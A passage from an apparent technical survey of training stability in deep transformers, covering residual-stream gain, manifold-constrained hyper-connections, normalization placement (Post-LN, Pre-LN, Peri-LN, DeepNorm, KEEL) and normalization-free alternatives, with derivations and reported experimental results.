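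The formulas predicted the signals and gradients of whole untrained models with a mean error of 6.8%, and they stayed within 10% for depths of up to 768 layers. Late in training, they also roughly described the gradients of a 64-layer Pre-LN model with 30 billion parameters, after 150,000 steps, and the residual stream of a 48-layer Pre-LN model, after 100,000 steps. Both models had already trained for a long time without failing, so these two results are weak evidence about runs that fail.

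*Transformers Get Stable* turns the accounting into a design, DeepScaleLM, which weakens the identity path slightly to make room for the update:

$$x_{\ell+1} = \lambda x_\ell + \beta f_\ell(x_\ell), \qquad \lambda^2 + \beta^2 = 1$$

If the input and the update both have variance 1, so does the output. KEEL, a Post-LN design, also scales the shortcut. In an untrained network, any value of $\beta$ works, because the branches make up for the gradient lost along the weakened identity path. During training, however, the updates become correlated with the residual stream and make it larger, and normalization then shrinks the gradient as it passes backward.

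A small $\beta$ preserves more of the gradient along the identity path. With $\beta^2 = 1/60$, this path alone carries 60% of the gradient back through 60 sub-layers, but with $\beta^2 = 0.1$ it carries only 4%. *Transformers Get Stable* found that after 50,000 training steps, gradients vanished at $\beta^2 = 0.1$ but were steady at $\beta^2 = 1/N$ for $N$ layers. A variance calculation on the untrained network would not have revealed a problem with either setting.

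### Several streams instead of one

The ordinary residual stream is as wide as the vectors the sub-layers process, so widening it normally makes the whole model more expensive. In 2024 Defa Zhu and colleagues proposed hyper-connections, which separate the two widths. Each token gets $n$ parallel residual streams, usually four, while the sub-layers keep their old width. With the streams as the rows of a matrix $X_\ell$, one sub-layer computes

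$$X_{\ell+1} = H_\ell X_\ell + w_\ell^\top f_\ell(r_\ell X_\ell)$$

The $n$ read weights $r_\ell$ combine the streams into a single vector for the sub-layer. The $n$ write weights $w_\ell$ set how strongly the sub-layer's output goes into each stream. The $n \times n$ mixing matrix $H_\ell$ exchanges information between the streams on the path that bypasses the sub-layer. The network learns all three mappings and recomputes them for every token from the current content of the streams.

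Unrolling the equation as before gives

$$X_L = \left(H_{L-1}\cdots H_\ell\right) X_\ell + \sum_{i=\ell}^{L-1} \left(H_{L-1}\cdots H_{i+1}\right) w_i^\top f_i(r_i X_i)$$

A product of learned matrices now replaces the identity, so the gain can compound again. If each mixing matrix has a gain of 1.14, the product of 60 of them has a gain of about 2,600.

Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, observed a gain of this size at DeepSeek in a 30-layer mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks, called experts. The model had 27 billion parameters, about 4 billion of them active for any one token. With hyper-connections, the loss surged around step 12,000 of 50,000, and the gradient norm became unstable at the same time.

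The forward gain is the largest absolute row sum of the product of the mixing matrices, and the backward gain is the largest absolute column sum. Both would be 1 with an ordinary residual connection, but the measured gains peaked near 3,000.

The gain plausibly caused the surge, but the evidence is only that the two coincided in one run. The run also recovered, and by the end the model with hyper-connections beat the ordinary one on all eight benchmarks that Xie and colleagues report, for example by 48.9 to 43.8 on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. Normalization probably helped, since it rescales each sub-layer's input however large the streams have become.

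A test of the untrained network would have missed the problem, because Zhu and colleagues chose starting values that make hyper-connections equivalent to an ordinary residual connection. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the input-dependent part of each mapping also began with a multiplier of only 0.01. The unrolled equation shows before training that the gain could compound, but not whether it will or at which training step.

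### Constraining the mixing matrices

Xie and colleagues designed manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC) to keep the exchange between streams without the compounding. mHC requires every mixing matrix to be doubly stochastic, meaning that no entry is negative and every row and column sums to 1. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, and the total over all streams stays the same.

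A doubly stochastic matrix cannot lengthen any vector. For any matrix, the square of the largest singular value is at most the largest absolute row sum times the largest absolute column sum, and here both are 1. If $A$ and $B$ are doubly stochastic, so is $AB$. It has no negative entries, its rows sum to 1 because $A(B\mathbf{1}) = A\mathbf{1} = \mathbf{1}$, and its columns sum to 1 by the same argument. The product over 60 sub-layers therefore has a gain of at most 1, whatever the network learns.

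The network produces an unconstrained matrix, and the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm converts it. The algorithm takes the exponential of every entry to make it positive, then alternately divides each column by its sum and each row by its sum. Suppose there are two streams and the exponentials are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The column sums are 5 and 2. Dividing by them gives rows of (0.8, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.5), which sum to 1.3 and 0.7. Dividing by those sums completes one round:

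$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.615 & 0.385 \\ 0.286 & 0.714 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rows now sum to 1, but the columns sum to 0.90 and 1.10. After another round the column sums are 0.99 and 1.01, and the matrix approaches

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2/3 & 1/3 \\ 1/3 & 2/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

If one entry of the token's vector is 3 in the first stream and 0 in the second, applying $H$ once changes these values to 2 and 1, and applying it again changes them to 1.67 and 1.33. The average stays at 1.5. The rows of an unconstrained matrix with 0.9 on the diagonal and 0.24 elsewhere sum to 1.14, so over 60 sub-layers it would multiply the average by 2,600.

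Xie and colleagues used 20 rounds per matrix. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the largest gain of the product fell from nearly 3,000 to about 1.6. The loss surge disappeared, and the gradient norm was about as steady as in the ordinary model. The final loss was 0.021 lower than the ordinary model's, and mHC scored higher than unconstrained hyper-connections on seven of the eight benchmarks.

Four streams add little arithmetic, but they require much more traffic to and from memory. After optimizing for this, Xie and colleagues measured a time overhead of 6.7%. In *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) found an overhead of 7% for their widest model and 27% for their narrowest.

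### How much the approximation matters

After twenty rounds, the columns still do not sum exactly to 1, and the error accumulates over depth. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (Liu, Zhang and Li, 2026) reports column sums of up to 2.0 in single matrices and up to 3.6 in the product over all layers of a 28-layer mHC model with 0.75 billion parameters.

Matrices close to the identity converge slowest. If the exponentials in the example were 2,401, 1, 1 and 1, the limit would have 0.98 on the diagonal, and the column sums would still be 1.6% off after 20 rounds.

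The error is bounded, however. Each round ends by normalizing the rows, so every row sums to 1 apart from rounding, and the same holds for the product. With four streams, a column has four entries between 0 and 1, so its sum cannot exceed 4 at any depth. The 3.6 that Liu and colleagues measured is close to this bound, which is nearly a thousand times smaller than the gain without the constraint. In their training runs, the gradient norm of the mHC model stayed as low as in models with exact constraints, while the unconstrained version had exploding gradients.

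Several research groups have made the constraint exact anyway. The variant mHC-lite builds each matrix as a weighted average of permutation matrices, which only reorder the streams. The number of permutations rises from 24 with four streams to 5,040 with seven, at which point the extra parameters reached 2 billion, more than three times the size of the base model. KromHC avoids this growth in parameters by combining smaller matrices, but it cannot represent every doubly stochastic matrix.

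The benefits of exactness look small so far. *Efficient and provably convergent end-to-end training of deep neural networks* (2026) reports a slight but steady improvement over the 20-round approximation in a small vision model. In *go-mHC*, Dandachi and Diggs-Galligan (2026) propose another exact method and find that it performs about as well as mHC-lite and KromHC in a 30-million-parameter language model.

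### Whether the streams still mix

Lost expressivity is a more serious objection. In the two-stream example, the difference between the streams shrinks from 3 to 1 to 0.33, and after 60 applications it would be too small to measure. The same averaging makes tokens alike in rank collapse, but here it acts on the streams of a single token. Keeping even a tenth of the difference over 60 sub-layers would require diagonal entries of at least 0.98, so the mixing matrices have to stay close to the identity if the streams need to differ.

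Liu and colleagues found this pattern in trained models. In a typical row of an mHC matrix, the largest entry was between 0.90 and 1, almost always on the diagonal. The similarity between streams also changed with depth in nearly the same way as in a model whose mixing matrices they had fixed to the identity. They suggest that the near-identity matrices may be why these models train stably.

An alternative, s²HC, keeps the row sums, column sums and largest singular value at 1 but allows negative entries, so the network can mix streams without necessarily averaging away their differences. On three models with 0.75 to 1.5 billion parameters, s²HC raised the average benchmark score by 0.2 to 1.1 points over the best doubly stochastic version, and gradients were stable. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the models are small and score near chance on some benchmarks.

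Zhang and colleagues tested directly which parts of the design are useful. They trained versions of a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, fixing some mappings and letting the network learn others:

| Read and write weights | Mixing matrix | Loss | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual connection | none | 1.678 | 52.4 |
| Learned | Unconstrained | 1.657 | 56.2 |
| Learned | Doubly stochastic (mHC) | 1.659 | 55.0 |
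| Learned | Identity | 1.660 | 55.4 |
| Fixed | Unconstrained | 1.660 | 56.0 |
| Fixed | Doubly stochastic | 1.678 | 52.5 |

With fixed read and write weights, unconstrained mixing gives nearly all of the improvement, but doubly stochastic mixing gives none. The improvement from mHC therefore seems to come from its learned read and write weights, which work just as well when the mixing matrix is the identity.

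Zhang and colleagues found that either mixing or learned read and write weights alone delivers most of the improvement, so whichever is added first appears to be responsible for it. In earlier preliminary tests, Xie and colleagues added mixing first. Unconstrained mixing alone lowered the loss by 0.022, and adding learned read and write weights brought the total reduction to only 0.027. They concluded that exchange between the streams was the most important part and designed mHC to preserve it, but they did not report results for learned read and write weights without mixing.

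With the identity as the mixing matrix, the update is

$$X_{\ell+1} = X_\ell + w_\ell^\top f_\ell(r_\ell X_\ell)$$

which restores the original identity path exactly. At 30 billion parameters, this version and mHC reached the same loss of 1.561, against 1.579 for an ordinary model.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a stress test on models with 230 billion parameters, at ten times the reference learning rate. The mHC model's gradient norm spiked to about 1.9 million, while the identity version's stayed bounded. The two designs differ only in the mixing matrix, so learned mixing must contribute to the spikes.

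The gain of the matrix product cannot explain the spikes, because four streams limit it to 4 even when the Sinkhorn–Knopp approximation is poor. But this limit applies only to signals passing through mixing matrices treated as fixed. The network computes those matrices from the streams, so gradients also flow back through that computation, including its 20 rounds of normalization. The doubly stochastic constraint does not limit gradients along this route, which makes it a plausible source of the spikes. An engineer monitoring only the gain of the product would have had no reason to expect them.

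Whether mixing is worth the risk also depends partly on how trained models use their streams. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained an mHC model with 781 million parameters and four streams, numbered 0 to 3. They set two streams to zero, measured how far the model's predictions shifted, then restored one of the two and measured how much of the shift disappeared. For streams 0 and 2, restoring either one undid 75% to 81% of the shift, so they are largely interchangeable. For streams 1 and 3, restoring stream 3 undid 82% of the shift, but restoring stream 1 undid only 67%. They found no pair in which both streams were indispensable. Setting a stream to zero puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest considerable redundancy.

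The redundancy may come from training all streams towards one goal. Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, adapted a text-search model so that half of its streams were used for matching exact words and the other half for matching meaning. The two halves became dissimilar in the last layers, and search results improved. When both goals shared all the streams, the streams stayed highly similar throughout. Specialization still helped when the mixing matrices were fixed to the identity, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues' results on a very different task.

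### Growth through the write weights

The doubly stochastic constraint does not apply to the write weights. In mHC they can take any value between 0 and 2, so a sub-layer's output can enter the streams at up to twice its size. Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) reports that in a mixture-of-experts model with 314 billion parameters and 53 layers, write weights above 1 amplified the outputs of successive sub-layers, and very large activations built up over depth.

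Motif 3 normalizes the input of every sub-layer, so a simple variance calculation suggests that variance grows additively rather than compounding. If each of the model's 106 sub-layers added an independent output of variance 1, a stream that started with variance 1 would reach 107 with write weights of 1 and 425 with write weights of 2. This growth is far from an explosion, but a few entries can grow much more than the average and cause trouble in low-precision arithmetic.

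Motif Technologies gradually reduced the upper limit on the write weights from 2 to 1 during pretraining. Starting at 2 preserved the original behavior, in which a typical write weight is about 1 early in training, and the lower limit later prevented amplification. Measurements by Peng and colleagues also point to the write weights, which grew with depth in their much smaller model while the read weights and mixing matrices remained steady.

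### Stability in the largest models

DeepSeek (2026) used mHC in both of its DeepSeek-V4 models, one with 284 billion parameters and 43 layers, the other with 1.6 trillion parameters and 61 layers. Both use four streams and 20 Sinkhorn–Knopp rounds. According to Zhang and colleagues, Tencent chose the identity version for the preview of its Hy4 model.

DeepSeek reports that its runs with constrained mixing still had loss spikes, which came back after rollbacks. The spikes consistently occurred together with outliers in the expert layers, and the routers seemed to make the outliers worse. Two measures kept training stable. For a while after a spike, DeepSeek used slightly older weights to choose the experts for each token, which stops the router and the rest of the network from reacting to each other immediately. It also capped certain values inside the feed-forward blocks at 10. DeepSeek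 says it does not yet fully understand why either measure works.

These spikes are consistent with what Xie and colleagues proved about mHC. In the unrolled equation, the constraint limits the products of mixing matrices, but the outliers arise inside the functions $f_i$, where it has no effect.

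## Where normalization is placed and what it does to gradients

The outliers that troubled DeepSeek arose inside the sub-layers. Normalization acts there directly, because it sets the size of what enters a sub-layer and, in some designs, of what comes out. Its position also determines whether the identity path stays intact. With $f_\ell$ again standing for an attention or feed-forward block, the three main placements are

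$$\text{Post-LN:}\quad x_{\ell+1} = \mathrm{Norm}\left(x_\ell + f_\ell(x_\ell)\right)$$

$$\text{Pre-LN:}\quad x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + f_\ell\left(\mathrm{Norm}(x_\ell)\right)$$

$$\text{Peri-LN:}\quad x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + \mathrm{Norm}\left(f_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(x_\ell))\right)$$

The original 2017 transformer used Post-LN. Pre-LN and Peri-LN leave the residual stream itself unnormalized between layers, so they normalize it once after the last layer. Peri-LN usually normalizes the token embeddings too.

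Following a gradient backward requires the Jacobian of normalization. For a vector $z$ with $d$ entries and root mean square $s$, leaving out the learned factors,

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{Norm}(z)}{\partial z} = \frac{1}{s}\left(I - \frac{z z^\top}{d s^2}\right)$$

The subtracted term removes one direction out of several thousand, so normalization in effect divides the gradient by $s$. If $F_\ell$ is the Jacobian of the block $f_\ell$, one sub-layer has approximately the Jacobian

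$$\text{Post-LN: } \tfrac{1}{s}(I + F_\ell) \qquad \text{Pre-LN: } I + \tfrac{1}{s}F_\ell \qquad \text{Peri-LN: } I + \tfrac{1}{s\,a}F_\ell$$

Here $s$ is the size of $x_\ell + f_\ell$ in Post-LN and of the residual stream $x_\ell$ in the other two, and $a$ is the size of the block's output. Only Post-LN divides the identity path by $s$.

Suppose that every block's output has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the stream, and that $F_\ell$ preserves a gradient's length on average. In Pre-LN, a stream that starts with variance 1 has variance $\ell$ when it enters sub-layer $\ell$, and that sub-layer multiplies the squared gradient by $1 + 1/\ell$. Over 60 sub-layers these factors multiply to 61, so the gradient grows by $\sqrt{61} \approx 7.8$ on its way back to the input. The final normalization first divides the gradient by the same 7.8, so it is small near the output and returns to its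 size before that division near the input. Peri-LN gives the same figures. In Post-LN, $s^2 = 2$ and each sub-layer multiplies the squared gradient by $(1+1)/2 = 1$, so the gradient's length stays constant.

### Why Post-LN is hard to train

Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, blamed large gradients near the output. For untrained networks with uniform attention, they proved that the last layers' weights have large expected gradients in Post-LN but not in Pre-LN. In the simple case above, the difference is the factor of 7.8 from the final normalization.

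Large gradients combined with a large learning rate make training unstable, which would explain why Post-LN needs warm-up. In "On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture", a Post-LN model trained on German-to-English translation scored about 34 BLEU (a measure of translation quality) with 4,000 warm-up steps and 8.45 with none. With 500 steps, it scored 31.16 at a peak learning rate of 0.0005 but only 2.77 at 0.001. Pre-LN models trained successfully without warm-up on all the tasks in the paper.

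*Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (Chen and Wei, 2026) locates the problem near the input instead. Each Post-LN sub-layer divides the gradient along the identity path by $\sqrt{2}$, so after 64 sub-layers only $2^{-32}$ of it is left, or about $2 \times 10^{-10}$.

The two accounts are compatible, since a gradient can be large at the top and shrink on the way down. But the second figure leaves out the gradient that flows back through the blocks, which in the simple case exactly offsets the shrinkage. *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers* (2020) reports vanishing gradients in untrained Post-LN decoders but not in Post-LN encoders.

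Training seems to upset the balance. *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that in models with 1.5 billion parameters, the Post-LN model's gradients shrank steadily towards the input at the end of training. The effect may not matter in shallow networks. *Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained nine-layer models to imitate a larger one, and Post-LN and Pre-LN finished with nearly equal losses of 2.7607 and 2.7603. The identity path alone would have carried 1/512 of the gradient through those 18 sub-layers. Adam can correct for a factor of that size, but not for one of $10^{-10}$, which would put the gradient far below the usual $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$.

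Adam also complicates Xiong and colleagues' account, because it makes the size of a step nearly independent of the size of the gradient. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) summarizes another explanation, that Post-LN depends more heavily on its blocks, so the same change in the weights changes the network's output more. In the simple case, each Post-LN block supplies half the variance of the stream it joins, whereas the sixtieth Pre-LN block supplies 1/61. This explanation fits Adam better because gradient size is not the direct cause. But Xiong and colleagues found that Post-LN also needed warm-up with plain gradient descent, where gradient size matters directly, so both mechanisms probably contribute.

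### Pre-LN's stream can be too small or too large

The Pre-LN Jacobian contains $F_\ell/s$, so a very small stream makes the gradient large. Takase, Kiyono and colleagues (2023), in *Spike No More*, turned this into a bound for an untrained network. They treat the feed-forward block as linear, with weight matrices of standard deviation $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. A random matrix of this shape has a largest singular value of about $\sigma(\sqrt{d} + \sqrt{d_\text{ff}})$, where $d_\text{ff}$ is the number of hidden units. Normalization contributes $1/\sigma_x$, where $\sigma_x$ is the standard deviation of the stream, and the identity path adds 1:

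$$\|J\| \le 1 + \frac{\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_x}\left(\sqrt{d} + \sqrt{d_\text{ff}}\right)^2$$

The attention block has a bound of the same form. Both bounds stay low when the sub-layer weights are small and the shortcut is large, meaning that $\sigma_x$ is large.

A widely used initialization meets only the condition on the weights. It gives all weights, including the embeddings, a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/5d}$, then multiplies the output matrices of the sub-layers by $1/\sqrt{2N}$ for $N$ layers. With 24 layers, $d = 2{,}048$ and $d_\text{ff} = 4d$, the stream starts at $\sigma_x \approx 0.014$ and the bound is about 38. Multiplying the embeddings by $\sqrt{d}$, as the original transformer did, raises $\sigma_x$ to 0.63 and lowers the bound to 1.8. Normalizing the embeddings also lowers the bound.

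Takase and colleagues trained models with 350 million and 1.7 billion parameters. With the usual initialization, the larger model had several early spikes and its loss exploded at about step 13,000. Models that met both conditions avoided spikes and tolerated higher learning rates. Very large embeddings worsened performance, however, so the shortcut should not be too large. The experiments support the remedy better than the derivation, which describes the network at step 0 and gives only an upper limit. Takase and colleagues also assume that sudden gradient growth causes the spikes, because the two tended to occur together in preliminary runs.

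Later in training, the stream tends to become too large. Kim and colleagues found that the stream's variance in Pre-LN models grew linearly with depth at initialization but roughly exponentially with depth after training on a few billion tokens. The loss does not penalize this growth. Multiplying the embeddings and the output matrix of every sub-layer by ten makes the stream ten times larger, but normalization removes the factor before every block and before the output logits, so the predictions stay the same.

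Kan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, reach a similar conclusion using optimal control theory. They treat depth as time and each block's output as a velocity, and show that the training problem for Pre-LN has solutions of unlimited size. Weight decay restores a limit, but for $D$ layers that limit is proportional to $(1 + C)^D$, where $C$ depends on the strength of the decay. The limit allows exponential growth but does not predict it, and the residual stream grew more slowly in their 1.5-billion-parameter Pre-LN model with tuned weight decay.

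### The curse of depth

Wenfang Sun and colleagues use the term "curse of depth" for the weakening of late layers in a growing residual stream. Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*, point out that after $L$ independent updates of length 1, the next block needs an output of length about $\sqrt{L}$ to overwrite the stream's contents. Sun and colleagues proposed multiplying the normalized input of layer $\ell$ by $1/\sqrt{\ell}$.

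If the updates shrink in proportion, the variance after 60 updates is about 5.7 instead of 61, and the sixtieth update contributes only 0.3% of the total instead of 1.6%. The remedy therefore gives late layers an even smaller share of the variance at the start of training, so any benefit must come from restraining growth during training.

How much late layers appear to contribute depends on the test. They hardly mattered for Llama-2-70B's question answering. Chen and Wei removed one layer at a time from two newer Pre-LN models of similar size, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, and measured how well they predicted web text. Removing one of the first few layers ruined the model. Beyond those, the damage increased with depth, the opposite of what the curse of depth suggests. Predicting the exact next token may need the last layers more than answering questions does, but neither test is conclusive.

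### Normalizing the output as well

Peri-LN prevents the weight matrices from controlling the stream's size. If a block's output matrix doubles, $F_\ell$ and $a$ both double, so $F_\ell/(sa)$ stays the same. Kan and colleagues prove this invariance and show that the average magnitude of the stream grows at most linearly with depth, and its variance at most quadratically. The bound on magnitude is proportional to the largest learned factor $\gamma$ in the output normalizations, and the bound on variance is proportional to its square. These bounds rule out growth that compounds over depth, but the stream can still grow during training if $\gamma$ increases.

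Kim and colleagues derived a related bound for the weights of the last feed-forward block. In Pre-LN, their gradient is proportional to the activations $h$ of the hidden units, so one huge activation produces a huge gradient. In Peri-LN it is at most

$$\frac{4\gamma\sqrt{d}\,\|h\|}{\|f\|}$$

where $f$ is the block's output. Since $f$ is $h$ times a matrix, both normally grow together and the ratio stays moderate. Their parallel argument for vanishing gradients in Post-LN is weaker. It relies on a very large $x_\ell$, but in Post-LN $x_\ell$ comes straight from a normalization, and an upper bound cannot show that a gradient vanishes.

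They then trained models of three sizes on 30 billion tokens, with five random seeds for each placement. Pre-LN and Peri-LN both used a learning rate of 0.002, which had worked best for Pre-LN. Five of the 15 Pre-LN runs diverged (two at 400 million parameters, none at 1.5 billion and three at 3.2 billion), and none of the Peri-LN runs did. If placement made no difference, all five failures would be Pre-LN runs only about 2% of the time. Tripling the warm-up did not make Pre-LN's gradient spikes rarer, but normalizing the outputs with $\gamma$ fixed at 1 was enough to reduce them.

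Kan and colleagues saw the same pattern in a model with 124 million parameters. One of five Pre-LN runs diverged with weight decay, and three of five diverged without it. No Peri-LN runs diverged in either case. All five runs without any normalization diverged.

On the quality of the runs that survive, the two groups disagree:

| Source | Parameters | Pre-LN loss | Peri-LN loss |
|---|---|---|---|
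| Kim and colleagues | 400 million | 3.43 | 3.34 |
| Kim and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 3.29 | 3.18 |
| Kim and colleagues | 3.2 billion | 3.20 | 3.11 |
| Kan and colleagues | 774 million | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| Kan and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 2.88 | 2.89 |

The losses are comparable only within a row, because the datasets differ. Kan and colleagues used settings tuned for Pre-LN and did not adjust them for Peri-LN. Kim and colleagues used a learning rate at which Pre-LN often failed, and the Pre-LN runs that did not fail had many gradient spikes. Peri-LN may therefore improve the loss mainly where Pre-LN is already close to instability.

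Kan and colleagues also multiplied every update by 0.1. In Peri-LN with $\gamma = 1$, each sub-layer then adds 0.01 to the stream's variance, so a variance that starts at 1 reaches about 2, instead of 97, after 96 sub-layers. This version had the lowest loss at all three sizes they tried, though its loss was only 0.01 lower than ordinary Pre-LN's in the two larger models.

### Post-LN with a stronger shortcut

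DeepNorm, from 2022, keeps Post-LN but enlarges the shortcut:

$$x_{\ell+1} = \mathrm{Norm}\left(\alpha x_\ell + f_\ell(x_\ell)\right), \qquad \alpha = (2N)^{1/4}$$

It also multiplies the initial value, output and feed-forward weights by $\beta = (8N)^{-1/4}$. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain why in *DeepLoop*. When the optimizer updates one sub-layer, the network's output shifts by an amount proportional to $(\beta/\alpha)^2$. One factor of $\beta/\alpha$ comes from the size of the update and the other from the output's sensitivity to it. A network with $N$ layers has $2N$ sub-layers, so the total shift is proportional to $2N(\beta/\alpha)^2$, which equals 1/2 at any depth.

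For a 32-layer model, DeepNorm sets $\alpha \approx 2.83$ and $\beta = 0.25$. At initialization, the two scaled matrices in each sub-layer reduce the variance of an output that would otherwise have variance 1 to $\beta^4 = 1/256$, and the identity path carries 98% of the gradient back through all 64 sub-layers. If training brings the outputs back to variance 1, each sub-layer keeps only $\sqrt{8/9}$ of the gradient on this path, and the total falls to 2%. This supports Chen and Wei's objection that DeepNorm depends on an initialization that training soon undoes.

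Their own design, KEEL, uses a much larger $\alpha$ and also normalizes the input of the block:

$$x_{\ell+1} = \mathrm{Norm}\left(\alpha x_\ell + f_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(x_\ell))\right), \qquad \alpha = L$$

where $L$ is the number of sub-layers. With block outputs of variance 1, the identity path carries

$$\left(\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 + 1}}\right)^L = \left(1 + \frac{1}{L^2}\right)^{-L/2}$$

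of the gradient, which approaches 1 as $L$ grows. For 64 sub-layers it is 0.992. KEEL is not immune to changes in the weights, but it has far more room for them: if the outputs became eight times larger, the path would still carry 61%. The extra normalization matters as well. With $\alpha = L$ alone, the model was less stable than Pre-LN and ended with worse results.

Chen and Wei compared stability by raising the learning rate linearly towards 0.05 over 5,000 steps and recording its value when training failed. With 64 sub-layers, Post-LN failed at 0.0003, DeepNorm at 0.00035, Pre-LN at 0.0077 and KEEL at 0.0101. The rate rose by 0.00001 per step, so Post-LN failed at about step 30 and KEEL at about step 1,010. The test therefore measures stability very early in training and cannot detect faults that build up later.

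The comparisons of fully trained models are more informative. Chen and Wei count every sub-layer as a layer, so their deepest model, with 1,024, has 512 layers in the usual sense. They trained each model on 250 billion tokens and averaged 14 benchmarks:

| Sub-layers | Peak learning rate | Pre-LN | KEEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.009 | 37.9 | 39.6 |
| 128 | 0.009 | 45.3 | 46.5 |
| 512 | 0.006 | 54.3 | 58.1 |
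| 1,024 | 0.003 (Pre-LN), 0.0045 (KEEL) | 57.9 | 60.9 |

At 1,024 sub-layers, Pre-LN was too unstable to train at KEEL's higher learning rate, so part of the difference at that depth may come from the rate. In a separate test with 512 sub-layers and equal learning rates, KEEL led by 1.0 to 3.3 points. In a longer run on a trillion tokens, again with KEEL at a higher rate, it scored 62.5 and Pre-LN scored 58.7.

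These models are unusually deep and narrow. The version with 512 sub-layers has 3 billion parameters and a stream only 1,024 numbers wide. The largest K2-Horizon model has 122 sub-layers and a stream six times as wide. Near that depth, KEEL's lead was 1.2 points. Chen and Wei expect smaller gains in wide models, which they say may need a larger $\alpha$, and they advise against KEEL when training data is scarce.

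The right $\alpha$ also depends on whether sub-layers share weights. Looped transformers run the same few layers $R$ times, so each update combines the gradients from all $R$ passes and then affects every pass. If those gradients point the same way, the output shifts up to $R$ times further than DeepNorm's calculation allows. Li and colleagues therefore raise the exponent in $\alpha$ from 1/4 to 1/2 and change $\beta$ to match. In small language models, the new rule made almost no difference with one pass and lowered the loss at every higher number of passes.

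### Replacing normalization

Normalization takes time to compute, and in trained networks its input-output curve often resembles a tanh. Two recent replacements, Dynamic Tanh (DyT) and Dynamic erf (Derf), therefore apply $\tanh(\alpha x)$ or $\mathrm{erf}(\alpha x)$ to each entry separately. Here $\alpha$ is a learned number, unrelated to the shortcut scale in DeepNorm. Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, asked what this does to gradients, using the averaged partial Jacobian norm (APJN):

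$$\mathcal{J}^{\ell',\ell} = \frac{1}{nd}\,\mathbb{E}\left\|\frac{\partial x_{\ell'}}{\partial x_\ell}\right\|_F^2$$

This is the sum of the squares of all derivatives of the stream at depth $\ell'$ with respect to the stream at depth $\ell$, divided by the number of entries ($n$ tokens times $d$) and averaged over random weights. It is the typical factor by which the squared gradient grows between the two depths. In the simple Pre-LN case above, the factor was 61 across 60 sub-layers.

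In both designs the variance of the stream grows in proportion to depth. Normalization divides the squared gradient by that variance, so each layer multiplies the APJN by about $1 + c/\ell$, and the product grows like $\ell^c$. A tanh passes a gradient only where its input is close to zero. The share of such entries falls with the standard deviation of the stream, not with its variance, so each factor is about $1 + c/\sqrt{\ell}$ and the product grows like $e^{2c\sqrt{\ell}}$. In Alekseev's results, the APJN from the last of $B$ layers back to layer $b$ is proportional to

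$$\left(\frac{B}{b}\right)^{\zeta} \ \text{for Pre-LN}, \qquad e^{(\sqrt{B} - \sqrt{b})/\sqrt{\lambda}} \ \text{for DyT and Derf}$$

to leading order. The Pre-LN growth is a power law, and the other is a stretched exponential. The exponent $\zeta$ never exceeds 1, but larger initial weights can make $1/\lambda$ as large as one likes. At the default initialization of the vision transformer that Alekseev tested, $\zeta$ is about 0.66, so doubling the depth multiplies the APJN by 1.6. For Derf with $\alpha = 1$, going from 128 to 256 layers multiplies it by roughly ten.

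The theory assumes uniform attention and tokens that are all equally similar, but on real images it typically came within a factor of 1.25 of the values Alekseev measured in the middle and late parts of an untrained 128-layer network. It also correctly predicted the direction of the effects seen in training. Derf models failed beyond a certain depth, and at a shallower depth when the initial $\alpha$ was larger, while Pre-LN learned at about the same speed at every depth tested. Derf also tolerated less variation in the initial weights. A lower learning rate, longer warm-up or smaller $\alpha$ helped, though $\alpha = 0.1$ slowed learning considerably. Each configuration was run once, usually for 10 to 20 epochs on small images, so these results show broad trends and may not carry over to language models.

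Franke and colleagues replace many normalizations with division by a fixed number, which keeps most of the benefit because the length of a high-dimensional vector varies little around its average. Their models needed up to 40% fewer steps to reach a given loss than an ordinary design with normalized queries and keys, and each step took less than 3% longer. Removing normalization altogether made training unstable.

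### What large models use

Pre-LN remains the usual choice. GPT-3, PaLM and Llama 3 use it, and Ren and colleagues described it as the standard in August 2026. Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 use Peri-LN. OLMo 2 uses a variant that normalizes each block's output but normalizes the queries and keys instead of the attention input. Kim and colleagues found this variant about as stable as Peri-LN, with a slightly higher loss in their two smaller models.

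The best placement may also depend on whether all the layers are trained from the start or added in stages. Ren and colleagues first trained nine-layer models in the ordinary way, and Post-LN and Pre-LN reached almost the same loss. They then repeated the comparison starting with three layers and adding three more at a time. This time Post-LN finished with a loss of 2.733 and Pre-LN with 2.766. The scale of the Pre-LN residual stream had changed between stages, so each new group of layers started from a less predictable input. The experiment used one random seed, but the gap was about eighty times the difference under ordinary training.

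## Attention scores and output scores that grow during training

Pre-LN and Peri-LN fix the size of the vector that enters an attention block. Inside the block, the query and key matrices multiply that vector, and neither design limits the scores that result. For tokens $i$ and $j$ with normalized vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$, the attention logit is

$$z_{ij} = \frac{(x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

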